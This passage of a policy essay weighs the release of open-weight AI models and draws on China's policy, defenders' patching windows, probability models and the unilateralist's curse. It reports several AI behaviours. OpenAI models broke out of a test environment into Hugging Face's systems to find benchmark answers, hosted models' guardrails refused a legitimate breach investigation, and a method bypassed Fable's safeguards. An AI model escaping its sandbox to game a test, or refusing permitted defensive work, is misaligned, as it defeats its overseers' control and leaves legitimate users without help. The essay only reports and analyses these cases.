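The Chinese government's motives matter as much as the companies', because the government can forbid a release. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, identify five reinforcing factors, including cheap training, geopolitical prestige and influence, and a wish to undermine the revenue of American AI companies. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power. Open models help offset that shortage and give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, does not settle whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity.

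On any of these accounts, the Chinese government supports openness because it expects releases to affect who uses Chinese models, who profits, or how fast Chinese technology improves. If its assessment changed, its policy could change too, regardless of what anyone believed about inevitability.

Beijing may already be reconsidering open releases. In early July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that this mirrored an American move in June, when the Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, then later removed the controls. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Fedasiuk's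 *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) says China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download.

In China, the prospect of dangerous capabilities spreading has led officials to look for ways to stop it, which is the opposite of what the futility argument recommends. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system, in which developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Under such rules, a company could be barred from releasing a model even if it expected its rivals to release theirs.

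Not everyone expects China to end open releases. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that openness brings the Communist Party too many political advantages to abandon. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not decided. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster adds that observers have predicted a forced closure since DeepSeek released R1, but open releases have continued.

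Altman's stated reason for releasing gpt-oss was that the world would otherwise build on Chinese open models. That reason would weaken if Beijing restricted access to China's best models. If American companies then published less, that would be much better evidence that expectations about rivals had influenced them than anything they have said so far. If they published as much as before, customers and chip sales would be the more likely explanation for their releases. Even a fall in releases would not show whether companies had been motivated by the belief that withholding is futile or by ordinary competition, because a Chinese closure would weaken both motives.

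## What restraint achieves, and when expecting releases defeats it

Developers who hold a model back rarely keep its capability from the public for good. What they gain is time, and a rough measure of its value is:

value of restraint = months gained × value of what people do in each month

The value of restraint depends on how long it delays the spread of AI capabilities and on what people do with that time. The argument that restraint is futile usually focuses on the length of the delay, which is short because rivals are close behind. But a short delay can still be valuable if people can do a lot with it, and a delay of any length achieves little if nobody uses it.

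### Patches and vaccines

A few months can matter a great deal in software. Once a company knows about a flaw, it can write a patch and send it to every affected computer at almost no cost per copy. A model that would help attackers find the flaw can also help defenders find it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos, says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

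Vaccines take much longer than patches. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Europe and America first authorised vaccines that December, which was extraordinarily fast. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. A four-month delay is long enough for several rounds of patching but is less than half the time it took to develop and authorise those vaccines. Nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that a terrorist has not yet designed, so time gained before an attack goes mostly into general preparation.

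Some of that preparation could be valuable. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is buying part of a dangerous virus. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from the first models that help amateurs make biological weapons. But someone has to require the screening, and Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that governments would much rather react to threats than prepare for them. If so, a delay before the first disaster will produce more software patches than laws requiring measures such as screening.

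Even patching has been slower than one would expect from the two-week average. By May 22, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches for flaws of every severity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without showing them the details.

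Anthropic gives several explanations. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and the count probably misses some patches. But maintainers are also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code did much better, using a weaker public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

So defenders are short of people to check and fix flaws, not models that can find them. Paying more maintainers could raise the value of a delay as much as lengthening it would. The formula also overstates the value of very short delays. If a comparable model became public after two months, attackers could start looking for thousands of flaws that defenders had found but not yet fixed.

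### Mythos, the June order and GLM-5.2

Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 partners in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic therefore accepted much of the futility argument's forecast, but still withheld the model from general release because it thought defenders could use the time.

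The US government then imposed a different kind of restraint. On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the model with guardrails. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic objected to the order, saying that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards and that this method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

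Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Sivesind saw this as a direct test of whether restricting American models slows adversaries, and thought the early answer looked like "no" (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*, an article in the security trade press).

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Nobody can train a model with 753 billion parameters overnight, so the order did not cause GLM-5.2, and the timing doesn't show whether American restrictions encourage Chinese releases.

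GLM-5.2 was not a substitute for Mythos either. The independent result Sivesind cites comes from the security firm Semgrep, which tested for one kind of flaw, where a program lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. On a score that combines flaws found with false alarms avoided, GLM-5.2 got about 39% and Claude Code got 32% to 37%. But Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding tool, not Mythos. In broader tests, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude models that came out before Mythos.

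GLM-5.3 was a better candidate for matching Mythos, but Z.ai did not publish its weights until around the end of August. Even if it was a full match, Anthropic's decision in April had kept the capability from being free to download for nearly five months.

The June order achieved much less. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as possible attackers, so the people who could have made best use of the delay lost one of their best tools. After two weeks the government let about 100 American organisations use the model again.

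### The defenders' window

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a security benchmark. A few weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI had been giving its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first, and open-weight models were a few months behind. He urged organisations to use those months to have AI search their systems, sort the findings by urgency and help fix them.

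In Brockman's example, an OpenAI model found 13 problems with his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. A hospital could not move that fast, because it has to make sure a fix doesn't interrupt patients' care. OpenAI sells the tools Brockman recommends, though he notes that competitors offer alternatives.

Brockman treats the arrival of open models as a deadline for defenders, although its date depends partly on developers' decisions. His essay discusses how to use the time before then well but doesn't discuss extending it. OpenAI had just signed the July letter in favour of open weights, so it supported the kind of release that brings that time to an end.

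Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach supports the case for open releases. Its security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the American models Claude Opus and Fable blocked this work because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that with GLM-5.2 the team finished in hours what would usually take days. The team ran the model on the company's own computers, so no stolen credentials or attack data had to leave its systems. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, the team would probably have needed longer.

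This is a good argument for having capable open models, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous model immediately. Hugging Face needed help reading logs, and a model several months behind the frontier was good enough. The company also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Giving approved defenders fewer restrictions would help with guardrails that block their work. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for them. The basic level removes the filters that block work such as investigating a breach, but many refusals remain. When OpenAI tested its models on requests involving advanced attack techniques, which some defenders need for their research, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% at the basic level, while a specialised model completed 95% at the stricter level. An organisation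 must apply before it can use either level, which is little help to one that has just discovered an attack, and the model still runs on OpenAI's computers.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in stages. Defenders would get hosted access first, and then vetted users could fine-tune the model without receiving its weights. The public could then use a monitored version before the developer decided whether to publish the weights. Until they were published, the developer could still withdraw the model. The developer would have to move through the stages quickly, or defenders would be practising against an outdated model.

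### When expecting a release makes it likely

How long one developer can delay the spread of a capability by withholding a model depends on what other developers do, which may depend on what they expect. A simple model shows how expecting others to release could be self-fulfilling.

Suppose that *n* other developers can build an equivalent model, and each publishes it with probability *p* during the next six months. The chance that at least one does is:

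*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Now suppose that *p* depends on what developers believe. If they think the chance of a release by others is below 50%, each publishes with a probability of 5%. If they think the chance is 50% or more, restraint seems pointless, and each publishes with a probability of 50%. A belief is self-confirming if the behaviour it produces makes it accurate.

| Other developers | Chance of a release if all think it unlikely | Chance if all think it likely | Beliefs that confirm themselves |
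|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 75% | both |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | both |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | both |
| 13 | 49% | over 99.9% | both |
| 14 | 51% | over 99.9% | only "likely" |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | only "likely" |

With five other developers, the prediction that somebody will publish can be self-fulfilling in Biggs's sense. If developers believe a release is unlikely, the chance of one is 23%. If they believe it is likely, the chance is 97% with nothing else changed, so either belief turns out to be right. With 14 other developers, the belief that a release is unlikely can't last, because the chance is 51% even if everyone is cautious. Developers who notice this come to expect a release, become less cautious, and make one almost certain.

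Open releases could move developers from the first situation to the second. They probably do more to increase the number of companies that can build a capable model than to speed up the richest companies. If developers release models because they think restraint is futile while *n* is five, and those releases help raise *n* to 14, the prediction becomes true whatever developers believed at first. Persuading them to be more optimistic would have worked earlier, but it no longer would.

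The probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that all developers are equally likely to publish, decide independently, share the same belief, and know how many others there are. These are strong assumptions, and real developers differ a lot. If one company has a 60% chance of publishing regardless of what it believes, the optimistic belief fails even if no other developer would ever publish.

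The most doubtful assumption is that belief changes behaviour so much. Since developers have many other reasons to publish or hold back, suppose that expecting a release raises *p* only from 5% to 10%:

| Other developers | Beliefs that confirm themselves |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | only "unlikely" |
| 7 to 13 | both |
| 14 or more | only "likely" |

With five developers, the pessimistic belief is now self-defeating, because holding it leads to only a 41% chance of a release. The belief can still be self-fulfilling, but only when the number of developers is neither too small nor too large.

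Restraint can be worthwhile even when a release is correctly predicted, because it can delay that release. Suppose developers decide again every six months with the same probabilities, and any release comes at the end of the period. The average wait for the first release is then 6/*P* months. With five developers, it is about 27 months at a *p* of 5% and 6 months at 50%. With 14 developers, it is about 12 months at 5% and still 6 months at 50%. Continued caution among the 14 would therefore roughly double the wait, even though a release in any given period is already more likely than not at 5%. A developer who gives up on restraint because the chance of a release has passed 50% may deprive defenders of six months they could have used.

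### "If I don't, someone else will"

People use the same argument to defend other work that they wish nobody did. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), a Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but expects an equally qualified person to take the job otherwise. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he cannot answer that the work is wrong in itself.

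Glover's reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of harm. Some harms have a sharp threshold, much as a single vote changes who wins an election only if the result is very close. Others grow by degrees. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

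An open release can do both kinds of harm. Public access to a capability has a sharp threshold, because the first release of an equivalent model ends the availability lag and a second adds little. For this harm, the excuse has some force if somebody else is about to publish. But a release also saves other developers some work, and may enable a few more of them to build the next model. The excuse is much weaker for those effects, because they accumulate like the stolen beans.

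Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects the next person's. One example is a loss of confidence in a currency, which works much like Merton's bank run. Someone whose choice seems to make no difference may therefore make one by starting or slowing a spiral. Glover admits that usually nobody can tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, and that such side effects won't always outweigh opposing reasons. He thinks a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a large effect, while most people's would have little. By the same reasoning, other developers would probably notice restraint by Moonshot or Meta more than by a small startup.

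Philosophers have discussed a similar excuse for selling arms to oppressive governments, that someone else would sell them anyway. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* distinguishes exporters who would sell only if the sale were unlikely to make a difference from those who would sell in any case. The same distinction matters for AI, because if every developer would publish only because it was sure that another would, nobody would need to go first, and they could all hold back. The excuse is sound only if some developer would publish for a different reason.

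It also works better for private gain than for the public good. The earlier formula for when a developer publishes counted both as one benefit, *b*. But an equivalent release by someone else would bring the same public good as well as the same harm. If *g* is the private gain, *B* the public benefit, *H* a harm greater than *B*, and *q* the chance of such a release, the developer should publish only when:

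*g* > (1 − *q*)(*H* − *B*)

When *q* is close to 1, a small private gain is enough to justify publishing. But if *g* is zero, the developer should never publish, however likely the other release is. If a developer claims that its release does no harm because an equivalent is coming, it can't easily also claim that the release does a lot of public good. To claim both, it would have to show that getting the model earlier helps the public more than it hurts.

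### The unilateralist's curse

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormously powerful explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and prompted Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case as a possible example of a more general problem.

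The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, even if all of them want only what is best overall. Each estimates the action's value with some error. Whether someone takes the action depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value.

In their model, each person's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action's true value is −1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of five people does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With 14 people it is 91%.

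The formula is the same as for open releases, but *p* now comes from honest mistakes. Even if no developer thought restraint was futile or wanted to make money, some could still publish a model that most developers rightly thought too dangerous. Commercial motives would make this more likely.

According to the futility argument, each developer has less reason to hold back as the number of developers grows, because someone else's release becomes likelier. Bostrom and colleagues say that each should instead become more cautious. In one version of their model, where most actions have a value near zero, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever they estimate the action's value to be positive. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, about 1.

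For a developer that cares only about the public good, the advice to be cautious is better. Its decision matters most if all the others hold back, because otherwise the public gets an equivalent model anyway. So it should consider what their restraint would imply about the danger. If several capable developers have looked at similar evidence and kept their models private, the one that wants to publish may simply be the most overoptimistic. But if the others held back to protect their sales, their restraint is little evidence of danger.

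There are good objections to treating the curse as a general case for restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse does not affect every group of people acting independently, since rational people can allow for it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Developers also read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent. That makes it less likely that one developer will be much more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that all of them will make the same mistake.

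### What shared rules would change

There is currently no shared standard for how openly developers should release their models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which the degree of openness allowed would depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting.

The curse model gives an idea of how much the decision rule matters. Suppose five developers estimate the value of publishing a model, with the same independent errors as before:

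| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful model (value −1) | Chance of publishing a beneficial model (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may publish | 58% | over 99.9% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |
| The average estimate must be positive | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Requiring unanimous agreement replaces one problem with its opposite, because the most pessimistic developer can block a good model. Averaging the developers' estimates works much better because their errors partly cancel. A shared testing body that combined several assessments could have some of this advantage, although competing companies might skew their estimates to suit their interests. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that sharing the evidence can be dangerous, and that people often still disagree after discussing it.

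An agreement could also stop the expectation of releases from being self-fulfilling. Suppose 14 other developers could publish an equivalent model, all of them expect a release, and nine sign an agreement not to publish. If the remaining five still expect a release and each keeps its probability of publishing, *p*, at 50%, the chance of at least one release is 97%, so the agreement has achieved almost nothing. If the agreement leads them to believe that a release is now unlikely, the chance falls to 23%. The agreement must cover enough developers to make that belief reasonable, and the others must know about it and trust it.

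When only a few developers can build a model, a credible public commitment from each not to release it might be enough. As the number grows, some will probably need to be legally bound. Governments can make this easier because one decision may cover many companies. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a model, the chance of at least one release would be about 23%. If all five instead followed a single government that had a 5% chance of allowing publication, it would be at most 5%. Beijing's policy could therefore matter more than the number of Chinese developers suggests.

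A ban on publishing model weights is easier to verify than a ban on training, since anyone can see when weights appear online. But by then nobody can recall them. Penalties might deter the next developer from publishing, but only good security can prevent a theft or leak.

### When withholding matters most

Agreements and political fights take effort, so developers and campaigners need to know which models justify it. Greenblatt guessed that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He put COVID's death toll at about 30 million and the added chance of a similar pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total depends on how far the chance exceeds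 0.1% and on how deadly an engineered pandemic would be.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people worried about AI systems escaping human control should not campaign against these releases. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open models help outside researchers study safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths but are too uncertain to justify campaigning for the releases.

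The case for withholding dangerous models depends largely on how useful they would be for safety research. One commenter said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could withhold the most dangerous models and still provide most of the research benefit.

Greenblatt would set a higher capability limit for open releases. He thinks publishing models would probably be bad once they could make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that could greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks publishing those would probably be bad too. He also opposes releases that would reveal important methods that competitors don't already know.

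He is not convinced that people should oppose earlier, less harmful releases just to set a precedent. He thinks this would mean a big political fight for a questionable gain, and he expects that large companies and governments probably won't want to publish the most dangerous models anyway.

But earlier releases could matter even if they set no precedent, because they may increase the number of developers who can later build the dangerous model. Greenblatt's approach depends on developers becoming cautious faster than their number grows. If the danger reduced each developer's chance of publishing the model to 1%, a release would be less likely than not with up to 68 developers. If the chance stayed at 5%, that would be true only with up to 13.
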